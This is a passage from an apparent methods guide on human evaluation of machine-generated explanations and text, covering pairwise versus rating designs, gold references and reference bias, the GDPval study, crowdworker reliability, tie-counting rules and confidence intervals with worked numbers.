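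Rare disasters are harder to detect. If A wins 95 comparisons slightly and loses 5 disastrously, B comes out ahead only if a disastrous loss counts more than 19 times as much as a slight one. With penalties of 1 for a slight loss and 2 for a disastrous one, A still leads 95 to 10. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that average ratings can hide such failures, and that a majority of wins can too.

Their solution is to have raters compare the systems instead of individual texts. Each rater reads several outputs from each system and estimates the percentage chance that one system is the better writer, so the rater decides how much a failure matters. In their experiment with stories, this method recovered all five expected preferences, whereas average ratings recovered two. But each rater read only five stories per system. If a system fails once in 20 outputs, just 23% of raters would see a failure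 in a random sample of five. A rating study can measure failures more directly by reporting the share of unacceptable texts, but this requires an extra yes/no question.

### More than two systems

Pairwise comparison requires many more judgments as the number of systems grows. Comparing every pair among *k* systems takes *k*(*k* − 1)/2 comparisons per item, which is 3 for three systems, 10 for five and 36 for nine. With 100 items and three raters per pair, nine systems would need 10,800 judgments.

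Comparing every system with the same opponent saves work, because nine systems then need only nine pairs. This works badly if the opponent is too weak. For example, most recent models would beat CoS-E nearly every time, so their win rates would hardly differ. Another way to save work is to compare only some of the pairs and estimate a single score for each system with a statistical model such as Bradley-Terry.

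Researchers can also ask raters to rank several outputs at once. *Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification* (2025) points out that a ranking of *k* texts implies a result for all *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs. Organizers of the WMT translation competitions used to have people rank five translations at a time, so each ranking yielded ten comparisons. These provide less information than ten separate judgments, because a rater who misreads one text will misjudge it relative to the other four. Raters also have to keep many texts in mind when rankings are long.

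In *Learning to Explain*, Nie, Bennett and Goodman (2019) used both ranking and rating to evaluate answers to why-questions. Their models completed sentences such as "The woman gave the man her phone number because". In the first study, 75 people each ranked 7 to 9 explanations, including the original human one, for each of 10 such prompts. The researchers converted the ranks to a scale from 0 (top) to 1 (bottom) and averaged them.

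The average score is the share of competitors that raters placed above a text, so lower is better. For sentences from news commentary, which had nine explanations each, the original averaged 0.267, meaning that about two of its eight competitors beat it on a typical prompt. The best model averaged 0.432, and a model trained on subtitles, which tended to answer "I don't know", averaged 0.811. Including such a weak competitor improves every other system's average, so the scores depend on which systems are compared.

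Ranks for single prompts can be odd. For the prompt about the phone number, "She was too busy to be bothered by the man" received a rank of 0.17, much better than the 0.5 for the original explanation, "She was attracted to him". Only 15 people ranked explanations from that dataset, so the ranks for a single prompt may come from one or two people.

The ranking could not show whether any of the explanations were good. In a second study, 60 other people rated either the original explanations or those of one model, from 0 (extremely bad) to 1 (extremely good).

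| | Original | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Overall goodness | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Plausibility | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Helpfulness | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| Relatedness | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Grammar | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Nie and colleagues describe the model's explanations as more good than bad, but the explanations' overall score was at the midpoint. The ratings also show that the model wrote more grammatically than the humans, which an overall ranking would have missed. However, no one rated both sources, so part of each gap could come from one group of raters being more lenient.

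### Cycles

With three or more systems, raters may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Such a cycle can arise even if every rater is consistent, as when three raters rank three explanations like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A | B | C |
| Rater 2 | B | C | A |
| Rater 3 | C | A | B |

Majority preferences among three explanations can form a cycle. For example, raters 1 and 3 might prefer A to B, raters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and raters 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each comparison then has a two-to-one majority, but no explanation beats both of the others. If three raters ranked three explanations at random, a cycle would occur one time in 18 (12 of the 216 possible combinations of rankings). *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) uses the same probability to prove that cycles become almost certain as the number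 of possible answers grows.

A single rater can also produce a cycle by judging each pair on a different quality, perhaps honesty for one and helpfulness for the next. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built test data this way. Combining criteria by majority can also produce cycles. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared language models on measures such as accuracy, speed and length of output, and let the majority of three measures decide each pair. It found cycles in 51 of 57 subjects, but the criterion was easy to meet, because a subject counted if any of the 20 possible sets of three measures produced a cycle.

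Cycles can also arise by chance. If three systems are equally good and a separate coin toss decides each pair, two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so a cycle appears a quarter of the time. A cycle with narrow margins is probably noise, and collecting more votes may remove it. If the margins are wide and the sample is large, raters probably disagree about what makes an explanation good, or judge different pairs by different standards, in which case there is no single correct order for the study to find.

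Averaging hides this problem. Each explanation in the table has an average rank of 2, which suggests that raters couldn't tell the three apart, although every rater had a clear favorite. Researchers should therefore publish the result for each pair alongside any overall ranking. They can also look for groups of raters with different but consistent orders. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) does this for language models' choices, recovering the separate orders behind cycles in the pooled data.

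## Choosing the gold reference and reading a win against it

Both designs can include a gold reference, but what the result means depends on how the researcher uses it. There are four common uses.

| Use of the reference | What raters see | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent in a pair | The reference and a system's text side by side, without labels | Which of the two raters prefer |
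| Hidden entry among the rated texts | The reference on its own, with the same questions as every other text | How good the reference is, and how far each system is above or below it |
| Visible standard | The reference, presented as correct, beside the text they are scoring | How close raters think the text comes to that reference |
| Source of facts | The reference, or facts taken from it, while they judge accuracy | Whether the text agrees with the reference |

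The GPT-3 study used human explanations in the first two ways. The ratings they received as hidden entries showed how weak CoS-E was as a comparison.

When the reference is hidden among the systems' explanations, raters score it too. If a system averages 3 stars and the reference 2, readers can see that the system beat a weak text. When raters see the reference as a labelled standard, they never score it, so readers can't tell from the ratings whether it is weak. Pairwise comparisons have the same problem unless raters can say that both texts are bad.

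### When raters can see the reference

Raters may mark down a good answer because it differs from the reference they are shown, a problem known as reference bias. For example, if the reference cites a girl's smile as evidence that she is happy, a rater may penalize the equally correct explanation that her team has just scored.

The most direct tests come from translation, where people who don't know the source language often judge a machine translation by comparing it with a human one. Fomicheva and Specia (2016), in *Reference Bias in Monolingual Machine Translation Evaluation*, had four groups of five English speakers score the same 100 machine translations from Chinese. Each group saw a different professional translation and judged how much of its meaning the machine translation expressed, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). The groups' average scores were 1.98, 2.34, 2.56 and 2.74.

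One machine translation read "But all this is beyond the control of you."

| Reference that raters saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| "But all this is beyond your control." | 3.4 |
| "But you can't choose that." | 2.8 |
| "However, you cannot choose yourself." | 2.0 |
| "However, not everything is up to you to decide." | 2.0 |

A rater who answered the question literally could reasonably give a 2, because "Not everything is up to you" is a weaker claim than "all this is beyond your control". The researchers wanted to know about the meaning of the Chinese sentence, but they asked about the meaning of the reference. The effect is also probably larger in this experiment than usual, because the researchers picked sentences for which the machine translation was much closer to some references than to others.

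Ma, Graham and colleagues (2017) disputed the result in *Further Investigation into Reference Bias in Monolingual Evaluation of Machine Translation*. The original analysis had relied on raters agreeing more when they saw the same reference (a kappa of 0.20) than when they saw different ones (0.16). Ma and colleagues found errors in the confidence intervals, and the corrected intervals overlapped. They also pointed out that some raters are stricter than others. Even among five raters who saw the same reference, individual averages differed by as much as 0.97 points, more than the 0.76 between the highest and lowest groups.

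This last comparison is weaker than it looks, because averages across five raters vary less than individual raters' averages. By a rough calculation from the published ranges, differences in strictness would typically separate the highest and lowest of four groups by only 0.3 to 0.4 points. The references may therefore have had some effect, but with so few raters per group, one group could also have been unusually strict.

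Ma and colleagues then ran a better-designed test. Crowdworkers scored the 100 Chinese-to-English translations in two separate runs, once beside an ordinary reference and once beside a version of the machine translation that a professional had corrected. The corrected version differs from the original only where the professional saw a problem, so harmless differences in wording shouldn't lower the scores. Each translation's score was the average of at least 15 judgments. If reference bias were strong, many good translations would score well beside the corrected version and badly beside the ordinary reference. Few did, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.89. A repeat with 70 English-to-Spanish translations gave 0.85. BLEU scores correlated at only 0.40 and 0.59 with the scores from the corrected versions.

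This is good evidence that people cope with differences in wording far better than BLEU does. But the researchers standardized the scores, which would remove most of the effect of a reference that lowered every score by a similar amount. The earlier experiment found this kind of difference in overall averages, so the two results may not conflict.

A later case suggests the opposite. At WMT 2019, raters separately scored the best German-to-English system's output and a human translation, each shown beside a second human translation as the reference. The scores did not differ significantly, which led to a claim that the machine had reached human quality. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) reports that the system's wording was much closer to the reference (a BLEU score of 35.9) than the human translation's (21.9). When two professional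 translators ranked all three texts with none marked as the reference, both preferred the human translation to the system's.

Toral concludes that reference bias contributed to the original result. However, the new study also used different raters. WMT had used crowdworkers and researchers. Toral's translators may have noticed errors that those raters missed. One non-translator in the new study strongly preferred the system, even with no visible reference.

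The evidence from translation is mixed, but the risk is probably greater for explanations, because two good explanations can give different reasons, while two good translations of a sentence should have the same meaning. Fomicheva and Specia recommend judging translations against the source text instead of a reference. For explanations, this means showing raters the question and answer but not the human explanation. If raters need an example of good work, it can come from a different question, so it shows the expected quality without suggesting a particular reason.

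### Checking facts against a reference

Raters sometimes need a reference because they can't judge the facts themselves, as with explanations of medical answers. The study then measures agreement with the reference, which is the same as accuracy only if the reference is correct and covers the point in question.

In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, two translations received low scores because of their references. One reference contained a mistake. The other translated "A straightforward man" into Spanish as "un hombre sincero" (a sincere man), while the machine wrote "un hombre sencillo" (roughly, a simple man). Both translations were acceptable, but they differed in meaning, so raters who had only the reference marked the machine's version down.

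Mistakes in references are common. At WMT, annotators mark errors in human translations as well as in system outputs. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) found that between 19% and 87% of the reference segments from 2022 to 2024 contained at least one marked error, depending on the language pair. Many of these errors are minor, but wrong names made up 3% to 15% of all marked errors in the three sets that counted names separately. A rater who trusts a reference with a wrong name will mark the correct name as an error.

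A researcher can use a human explanation for fact-checking by listing the facts it contains and having a second person verify them. Raters should know that a statement missing from the list may still be true, and they need an option for statements they can't check. If they answer the overall question before they see the list, the list can't influence their answer.

### Testing a dataset before treating it as gold

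The simplest way to check whether a reference is good is to have people rate it. *WT5?!* did this for 100 examples from each of four datasets, asking five crowdworkers a yes/no question: does the explanation support the label? An explanation passed if at least three of the five said yes. Each batch of ten examples included a question with a known answer, and the researchers replaced any batch in which the rater got it wrong. They tested explanations from their own model, WT5-11B, the same way.

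| Dataset | Dataset's own explanations that passed | WT5-11B's explanations that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 99% | 94% |
| e-SNLI | 78% | 90% |
| MultiRC | 51% | 50% |
| CoS-E | 16% | 30% |

Explanations in Movie Reviews and MultiRC are passages highlighted in the input, while those in e-SNLI and CoS-E are free text. Raters saw one highlighted passage at a time, so a passage that makes sense only together with another could score poorly. This may have lowered the scores for MultiRC, a reading comprehension dataset.

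The researchers concluded that WT5-11B explained its answers at a human or superhuman level. For CoS-E, this means that raters accepted 30% of the model's explanations and 16% of the dataset's, so they rejected most of both. One CoS-E question asks what you fill with ink to print. The answer is "printer", and the human explanation is "health complications". Movie Reviews is a much better reference, because a system that matched its explanations would be giving reasons that raters almost always accept.

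A weak reference also distorts similarity scores. The WT5 researchers wrote some CoS-E explanations themselves, which scored 0.51 out of 100 on BLEU against the dataset's explanations. WT5-11B, which was trained on CoS-E, scored 5.17. Both scores are very low, but the model's is about ten times as high. A likely reason is that the model had learned to imitate the dataset's odd style.

Yao and colleagues instead tested human explanations by measuring how much they helped a model choose the right answer. They trained T5-base, a small language model, once on the questions alone and once with the human explanation included in each question. They also gave explanations to the model that had trained without them. The table shows the share of correct answers.

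| Dataset | No explanations | Explanations in training and testing | Explanations in testing only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 57.2% | 98.9% | 74.6% |
| CoS-E, later version | 60.8% | 80.3% | 61.0% |
| CoS-E, earlier version | 69.5% | 87.8% | 64.5% |
| e-SNLI | 90.7% | 98.1% | 67.6% |
| ComVE | 88.0% | 94.9% | 52.7% |

The task in ComVE is to pick which of two sentences goes against common sense. Explanations helped on every dataset when the model had trained with them, and even those in the later version of CoS-E raised accuracy by 19.5 points. When the model saw explanations only in testing, they often made its performance worse. Yao and colleagues suspect that negative wording, such as an explanation of why something is not the case, caused this.

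The gains are consistent with people's harsh judgments of CoS-E. "Being employed applying for job" explains nothing to a reader, but it contains the correct answer, so a model can learn to pick the option that the explanation mentions. The same shortcut probably accounts for part of ECQA's near-perfect 98.9%. Yao and colleagues caution that a high score on their measure may not reflect quality as people perceive it. They also argue that researchers shouldn't automatically treat human explanations as gold. This table supports that argument, since explanations that help train a model may still be poor ones for people, and therefore a poor reference in a study of how well a model explains.

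### GDPval, a comparison with expert work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is the leading recent example of a pairwise study with a strong human reference, though it covers professional work rather than explanations. OpenAI built the test with professionals who had 14 years of experience on average. Each task has a request, often with supporting files, and the reference is a professional's finished work, such as a report, spreadsheet or presentation. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. OpenAI has released 220 of the 1,320 tasks, five for each of 44 occupations.

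The researchers tested seven models on the 220 tasks. Each model did every task three times, and three experts from the same occupation graded each attempt. The graders saw the request, the files and two or more unlabeled pieces of work, then ranked the work and explained their rankings in writing. This gave nine comparisons per task for each model, or 1,980 per model. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so evaluating one model took around 2,000 hours, about a year's work for one person.

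Claude Opus 4.1, the best model, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. This result is far more impressive than GPT-3's lopsided win over CoS-E, because its outputs were compared with careful work by professionals. It still falls short of equality, because ties count in the model's favor and a model as good as the professionals would score above 50%.

The win-or-tie rate also reflects presentation. Claude did especially well on formatting and layout, while GPT-5 was more accurate and lost mainly because of formatting errors. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its files for these errors and had it choose the best of several attempts, its win rate rose by about five points. The written reasons are useful because an overall preference doesn't show how much of a model's score came from how its output looked.

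The researchers blinded graders by removing model names from the files, but they left the style and content unchanged and acknowledge that graders may have guessed the source. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. The published results can't show whether any such guesses raised or lowered the models' scores.

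Agreement between the experts was 71%, counting identical verdicts as full agreement, a tie paired with a win or a loss as half, and a win paired with a loss as none. Two graders who tossed coins to choose between a win and a loss would score 50%. Chance agreement is higher for weak models, because almost everyone prefers the human's work. GPT-4o, for example, had a win rate of 12.5%. Ignoring ties, two graders who voted for it at random one time in eight would agree 78% of the time. The 71% is an average across models, so it is hard to tell how far the experts agreed beyond chance. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that Krippendorff's alpha applies less directly to ordered verdicts like these, although alpha can weight disagreements by size.

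They did have other experts judge how bad GPT-5's work was when it lost to the human's, a check that more pairwise studies should copy. The experts called the work catastrophic, for example because of a wrong diagnosis, in about 3% of their ratings, and bad but not dangerous in about 26%. In another 23%, they disagreed with the original verdict and preferred GPT-5's work. In the remaining half or so, they found it usable but worse than the human's, so work that lost to a strong reference was often still decent. The researchers applied this check only to losses. A similar check on wins would have shown how often another expert reversed them, and whether the winning work was good enough to use.

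OpenAI's later models have scored much higher. Fortune (2025) reported in December that GPT-5.2 matched or beat the experts 70.9% of the time. This is comparable with Claude's 47.6% only if experts also graded GPT-5.2's work. OpenAI also has an automated grader, which agreed with human experts 66% of the time, and less often when it judged the company's own stronger models. Scores can also differ in whether they count ties, and the public leaderboard lists wins separately from wins plus ties, as the research group Epoch AI explains. In 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* presented that model as the state of the art in professional work, but the company reported no GDPval result for it, according to EconoTimes (2026).

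### When systems beat the reference

A reference becomes less useful once most systems beat it. Pairwise comparisons against it then barely distinguish the systems. If raters are shown it as the standard, they may treat any departure from it as a flaw, even an improvement.

Machine translation has already reached this point for some languages. Kim and colleagues report that the human reference ranked first in five of six language pairs at WMT in 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three they examined from 2024. Only English-to-German appeared in all three years, so it gives the fairest comparison. Its two references ranked 1st and 3rd of 16 entries in 2022 and 6th and 9th of 19 in 2024. In 2023 it had only one reference, which ranked 1st of 13.

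A reference can rank low because the systems are excellent or because the reference is bad. In 2023, the Chinese-to-English reference came 12th of 16, with errors in 87% of its segments. It was a careless translation, which a researcher should replace. The 2024 English-to-Spanish reference was fairly accurate, with errors in only 19% of its segments, but it still came 8th of 15 because many systems were better. Including the reference as a hidden entry makes it possible to tell the two cases apart.

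One remedy is to use a stronger reference. Wiegreffe and colleagues wrote 115 careful explanations for GPT-3's prompt, and explanations of that quality would have been harder to beat than CoS-E's. Researchers should commission the new reference before seeing the systems' outputs. They should also have raters compare it with the old one, so that readers can relate new results to earlier ones.

The stronger reference could also come from a machine. Patwardhan and colleagues suggest replacing the human work in GDPval with work from increasingly strong models, so that the test can always measure further improvement. The researcher could then rank models against each other but could no longer tell how they compare with people. The researcher would also have to save the reference model's outputs, because companies change and withdraw their models.

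Another remedy is to use several human references for each item. A system might beat one writer because that writer had a bad day or writes in a style that raters dislike, but it is less likely to beat three writers for such reasons. The researcher should report the result against each writer separately. If a study instead counts a win only when the system beats every reference, a system of the same quality as the *k* human writers would win 1/(*k* + 1) of the time, assuming no ties, because each text is equally likely to be the best. That is 50% with one reference, 33% with two and 25% with three. A system that beat both of two references in 40% of cases would therefore be doing better than a system that only matched the writers.

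Adding references does not always make similarity scores more accurate. *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) found that, for high-quality translations, BLEU scores based on several references agreed with human judgments no better than scores based on one, although a different way of combining the references was more effective.

### Comparing a second human with the first

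Even with a good reference, researchers often don't know what score would count as human level. It may not be 50 percent, because one person's explanations may be much better than another's, and the rule for ties also affects the figure. Researchers can measure it directly by having raters compare a second human writer's explanations with the reference, using the same items, raters, instructions and tie rule as for the system.

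Toral's study of German-to-English translation includes this control. The raters ranked three translations of each of 317 sentences: the WMT reference, the second human translation and the machine translation. The table gives the percentage of sentences for which each rater preferred one translation or the other; the rest were ties.

| Comparison | Translator 1 | Translator 2 | Non-translator |
|---|---|---|---|
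| Machine against reference | 40 to 39 | 46 to 42 | 59 to 22 |
| Second human against reference | 49 to 35 | 56 to 37 | 30 to 40 |
| Second human against machine | 46 to 34 | 57 to 35 | 19 to 66 |

The machine matched the reference, which was the weaker of two human translations, and lost to the better one (third row). Leaving out ties, the machine won 51.8% of the two translators' comparisons with the reference (first row), while the second human won 59.1% (second row). With only the first row, a reader could conclude that the translators considered the machine as good as a human.

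The non-translator's choices lead to the opposite conclusion. This rater preferred the machine to both humans, and preferred the reference to the second human. One person's choices are weak evidence, but they show that the human benchmark depends on who is judging, so a researcher can't apply this study's 59.1% to another study with different raters.

The same control would have helped readers interpret GPT-3's 78.9% of votes against CoS-E. Yao and colleagues cite other research in which people preferred ECQA's explanations to CoS-E's. If ECQA had also won about 79% of votes under the same conditions, readers would have known that GPT-3's result was no better than a competent human's. GDPval's comparisons also use one expert's work per task, so they don't show how often a second expert would have beaten the first.

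A new study can have two groups of writers explain the same items under the same instructions. If one group is meant to be the better writers, it should have the same role in every comparison, as in Toral's comparison. If the groups are interchangeable, the researcher can randomly choose which explanation is the reference for each item. The human challenger should then win about as often as it loses, so the researcher mainly needs to measure how often two humans tie. If they tie in 20% of comparisons, human level is a win-or-tie rate of about 60%, and a system that scores 52% has not reached it.

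## Raters, sample size and the calculation of the result

In Toral's study, the professional translators and the non-translator disagreed about whether the second human translation was better than the machine's, so the choice of raters can reverse a result. The rule for counting their votes can also change the result. An apparently clear lead may disappear once the researcher accounts for the small number of voters.

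### Whether crowdworkers can tell human from machine text

Many studies use crowdworkers because they are quick and cheap to recruit. Karpinska, Akoury and Iyyer (2021), in *The Perils of Using Mechanical Turk to Evaluate Open-Ended Text Generation*, tested how well they judge stories. For each of 200 prompts, the study used one story written by a person and one generated by GPT-2, a 2019 language model whose output often went off topic. Three Mechanical Turk workers rated each story from 1 to 5.

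Three groups of workers rated only the human stories, each on a different day. A fourth group rated only GPT-2's stories, and a fifth rated the human and GPT-2 stories for the same prompt together. Three English teachers rated all the human stories and, a week later, all of GPT-2's. Each cell below gives the average for the human stories first.

| Raters | Coherence | Relevance to the prompt | Grammar |
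|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers, separate groups | 3.92–4.11, 3.82 | 3.46–3.71, 3.44 | 3.86–4.00, 3.94 |
| Crowdworkers, both stories together | 3.83, 3.39 | 3.49, 2.70 | 3.83, 3.82 |
| Teachers, a week apart | 4.38, 3.73 | 3.82, 2.54 | 4.50, 4.56 |

A researcher who ran only the third day's task would have found GPT-2's stories about as relevant as the human ones (3.44 and 3.46). When workers saw both together, the gap grew to 0.79 points, mostly because GPT-2's score fell. Apparently, people lower their standards when they see only weak stories, but not when a better one is on the same page. The workers were still giving ratings, so a rating study can get this benefit by showing texts side by side, without asking for a preference.

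The teachers noticed the difference without seeing the stories together, but the comparison with crowdworkers isn't quite fair. The same teachers rated both sets, so they could apply their standards from the human stories to the other set. They also said they needed 10 to 20 stories to get used to the scale, while most crowdworkers rated only one or two, so practice may explain part of the teachers' advantage.

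In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021), 780 crowdworkers each read five stories, news articles or recipes, one at a time, and guessed whether a person or a machine had written each one. They were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% of the time, no better than chance, when it was GPT-3.

Clark and colleagues then tried three kinds of brief training on new participants. Written advice on what to look for raised accuracy to 52%, and three practice texts with the answers explained raised it to 55%. Pairing each practice text with one from the other source gave 53%. Only the unpaired practice texts produced a significant improvement overall, but not for stories, news or recipes separately. These results don't contradict the other study, whose workers saw both texts for every judgment and judged output from a weaker model.

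People who can't identify a machine's text may still be able to judge its quality, since a perfect imitation would fool everyone. The reasons untrained raters gave are more worrying, because in a sample of their comments 47% of the points concerned form, such as spelling and style, and 25% concerned content. After the practice texts, 33% concerned form and 50% content. This shift matters for explanations because a fluent explanation can still be empty or wrong.

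### Choosing, screening and paying raters

Who should rate the explanations depends on the claim being tested. A pharmacist can check whether an explanation of a drug interaction is correct, but only patients can show whether patients find it clear. Crowdworkers are most useful for judging language. Gehrmann and colleagues cite one study in which crowdworkers judged the linguistic quality of summaries better than the content, and another that recommended that experts judge usefulness and redundancy.

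Many researchers screen crowdworkers by approval rate, the share of past tasks that employers accepted. This filters out very few people, because employers rarely reject work. Karpinska and colleagues cite an estimate that 95% of Mechanical Turk workers have a rate of 98% or more.

An exam is more informative, but it can select raters for their opinions as well as their care. In the GPT-3 study, Wiegreffe and colleagues scored applicants against their own answers to up to 18 questions and set the pass mark at 11, the median score of the first 17 people. Anyone who passed had understood the task, but also tended to agree with the researchers about what makes a good explanation. An exam of clear-cut cases would reduce this problem.

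Working time can help identify raters who don't read the text, if the researcher measures it properly. Mechanical Turk's own figures are too high for workers who open several tasks at once. The platform reported an average of 360 seconds per story for one worker, but the gaps between that worker's submissions averaged 22 seconds, with a median of 13. When Karpinska and colleagues removed everyone with a median below 40 seconds, they lost 42% of the ratings on average.

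Paying raters by the item encourages this haste. At 20 cents a story, the rate in that study, a worker who takes 13 seconds per story earns about $55 an hour. Researchers can limit how many items each person rates, or pay for a fixed amount of time. Better raters need not cost much more. Three teachers cost $187.50 for 200 stories, compared with $144 for crowdworkers.

### Carelessness or different tastes

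A single alpha can't show whether raters were careless or had different preferences, but comparing alphas across questions can help. For GPT-2's stories, the teachers' alpha was 0.54 for relevance and −0.07 for likability. They evidently read the stories, or they wouldn't have agreed that well on relevance, so their disagreement about likability is probably a matter of taste.

When crowdworkers rated the human stories on the first day, alpha ranged from 0.11 to 0.27 across the four criteria. On the second day, with the same stories and instructions but new workers, it ranged from −0.04 to 0.02. Differences in taste would be unlikely to remove agreement on grammar and relevance as well as likability, so the workers may have been careless. Removing the fastest workers from the second day raised the average coherence rating from 3.92 to 4.33, which also suggests carelessness.

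Two checks from the rating task, repeated items and swapped explanations, also help distinguish careless raters, who will often fail at least one, from people with unusual tastes, who should pass both.

Raters can also discuss their disagreements. Two of the teachers met to discuss 60 of the cases on which they had differed most, after first rating them again without seeing their old scores. In about 20% of cases, one of them disagreed with their own earlier rating because of a lapse. Other differences came from missing background knowledge or from slang, which one teacher marked down as bad grammar and the other accepted as suitable for the story. After discussion they agreed on 80% of the stories, and the remaining disagreements came from differences in how strict they were. People may give way in a discussion without changing their minds, so the original ratings should remain the study's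 data.

A researcher should remove careless raters by a rule fixed in advance, based on the time they take or their answers to test items. Gehrmann and colleagues advise against removing raters for disagreeing with the others, unless the researcher knows that subjectivity isn't the cause. When raters disagree because their tastes differ, the disagreement is a finding, and publishing each rater's votes lets readers see it.

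High agreement doesn't guarantee good judgments either. In the study by Clark and colleagues, the participants with the highest alpha (0.11) identified the source correctly only half the time. Statistically significant agreement can also be weak. *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (2026) reports a planned sample of 200 dialogues with five raters each, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an intraclass correlation as low as 0.06. At that correlation, even the average of five ratings would have a reliability of only about 0.24.

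### One set of votes, four headlines

The researcher has to decide how to treat ties when calculating the result. In 750 judgments comparing GPT-3's explanations with those in e-SNLI, GPT-3's won 305, tied 73 and lost 372.

| Treatment of ties | Calculation | GPT-3's score | A headline it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| As wins | (305 + 73) ÷ 750 | 50.4% | GPT-3 matches or beats humans more than half the time |
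| As half a win | (305 + 36.5) ÷ 750 | 45.5% | Humans have a modest lead |
| Dropped | 305 ÷ 677 | 45.1% | Raters with a preference choose the human 55% of the time |
| As losses | 305 ÷ 750 | 40.7% | GPT-3 wins only four times in ten |

All four headlines are accurate. Wiegreffe and colleagues chose the most favorable one, reporting that GPT-3's explanations were at least as good as the human ones more than half the time. Counted the same way, the human explanations were at least as good as GPT-3's 59.3% of the time. With this many ties, two equally good systems would each have a win-or-tie rate of 54.9%, so GPT-3's 50.4% is below parity.

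Counting ties as half a win avoids this problem, because equal systems always score 50%. Dropping ties also puts parity at 50%, but it can exaggerate a lead. A system with 6 wins, 4 losses and 90 ties would score 60%, although raters saw no difference in 90% of the comparisons. Net preference is wins minus losses, divided by all comparisons including ties, which here gives (305 − 372) ÷ 750, or −8.9 points. Whichever score a study uses, it should also report the numbers of wins, losses and ties so that readers can calculate the other scores.

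### How uncertain the lead is

Another 250 sentence pairs or another group of raters would have given a somewhat different result. A 95% confidence interval shows how different it might be. If researchers repeated a study many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

To calculate it, score each win as 1, each tie as 0 and each loss as −1. The average is the net preference, and the variance, a measure of how much the scores spread, is:

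variance = share of wins + share of losses − (net preference)²

For these votes, that is 0.407 + 0.496 − 0.008, or about 0.895. The standard error is the square root of 0.895/750, about 3.5 points. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, from −15.7 to −2.2, so humans appear to be ahead.

This calculation treats the 750 judgments as independent, but three people judged each item. If a human explanation is excellent, all three will probably vote for it, so the second and third votes add less information than votes on new items would. If raters of the same item always agreed, the study would effectively have only 250 observations. The interval would then run from −20.7 to +2.8, which includes zero, so the human lead could be due to chance.

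Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes clustered standard errors as a sliding scale between these extremes. When every item has the same number of raters, the position on that scale depends on a simple correction. The researcher multiplies the variance of the average by

1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the number of raters per item and r is the correlation between their votes on the same item. If r is 0, the correction is 1 and nothing changes. If r is 1, the correction is m, which reduces the 750 judgments to 250. Alpha for this comparison was 0.22, and alpha is close enough to such a correlation to suggest an r of about 0.2. The correction is then 1 + 2 × 0.2, or 1.4, and the interval runs from −16.9 to −0.9. Humans are still ahead, but only just.

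A researcher who has the individual votes doesn't need to estimate r. A computer can draw 250 items at random from the original 250, allowing repeats, keep all three votes for each and recalculate the net preference. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions in this way because its paraphrases of the same question are not independent. It also cites a finding that the standard errors reported in typical language model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

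Votes cluster by rater as well. Only eight people made all 750 judgments, about 94 each, and some may have liked GPT-3's style more than others. The full correction is

1 + (m − 1)r + (b − 1)s

where b is the number of votes per rater and s is the correlation between one rater's votes on different items. Because b is so large, even a tiny s matters. Suppose four of the raters leaned toward the human explanations by 18 points in the long run and the other four had no preference. That would make s about 0.01, which adds 0.93 to the correction.

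| Assumption | Correction | 95% interval for net preference |
|---|---|---|
| All votes independent | 1.0 | −15.7 to −2.2 |
| Some agreement on each item (r = 0.2) | 1.4 | −16.9 to −0.9 |
| The same, with slightly different leanings (s = 0.01) | 2.3 | −19.3 to +1.4 |
| Complete agreement on each item (r = 1) | 3.0 | −20.7 to +2.8 |

The published totals show that the eight raters, taken together, preferred the human explanations, but not how much the raters differed or whether another eight would have the same preference.

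Ignoring raters can produce false discoveries in rating studies too. Steen and Markert simulated studies comparing equally good summarizers, with 100 documents and three judgments per summary. When the same three people judged every summary, standard tests found a difference in about 40% of the studies, instead of the intended 5%. With 60 raters, they still did so in about 8%. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled ratings of toxic comments and made one simulated model worse than another. Once they kept track of which people had rated which batch, the number of ratings needed to detect the difference rose from 500 to 2,500 on four of their eight measures.

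Some dependence between scores is helpful. If the same items have ratings for both systems, the researcher should subtract one system's score from the other's on each item and calculate the uncertainty of those differences. Hard items lower both scores, so much of the variation cancels out. When the two sets of scores are equally variable and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of a third, but his formula gives a half.)

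### How many judgments to collect

A researcher can run the same calculation in reverse before the study to find the sample size. This requires the smallest difference worth detecting and the power, which is the chance of detecting it if it exists. The usual choice is 80%. The number of independent judgments is then

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × variance ÷ (net preference)²

where 1.96 comes from the 95% interval and 0.84 from the 80% power. Suppose the researcher wants to detect a net preference of 10 points and expects about 10% ties, so that one system wins 50% and the other 40%. The variance is 0.90 − 0.01, or 0.89, and n is 7.84 × 0.89 ÷ 0.01, about 700.

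| Net preference to detect | Independent judgments | With three raters per item and r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 170 | 240 (80 items) |
| 10 points | 700 | 980 (330 items) |
| 5 points | 2,800 | 3,900 (1,300 items) |

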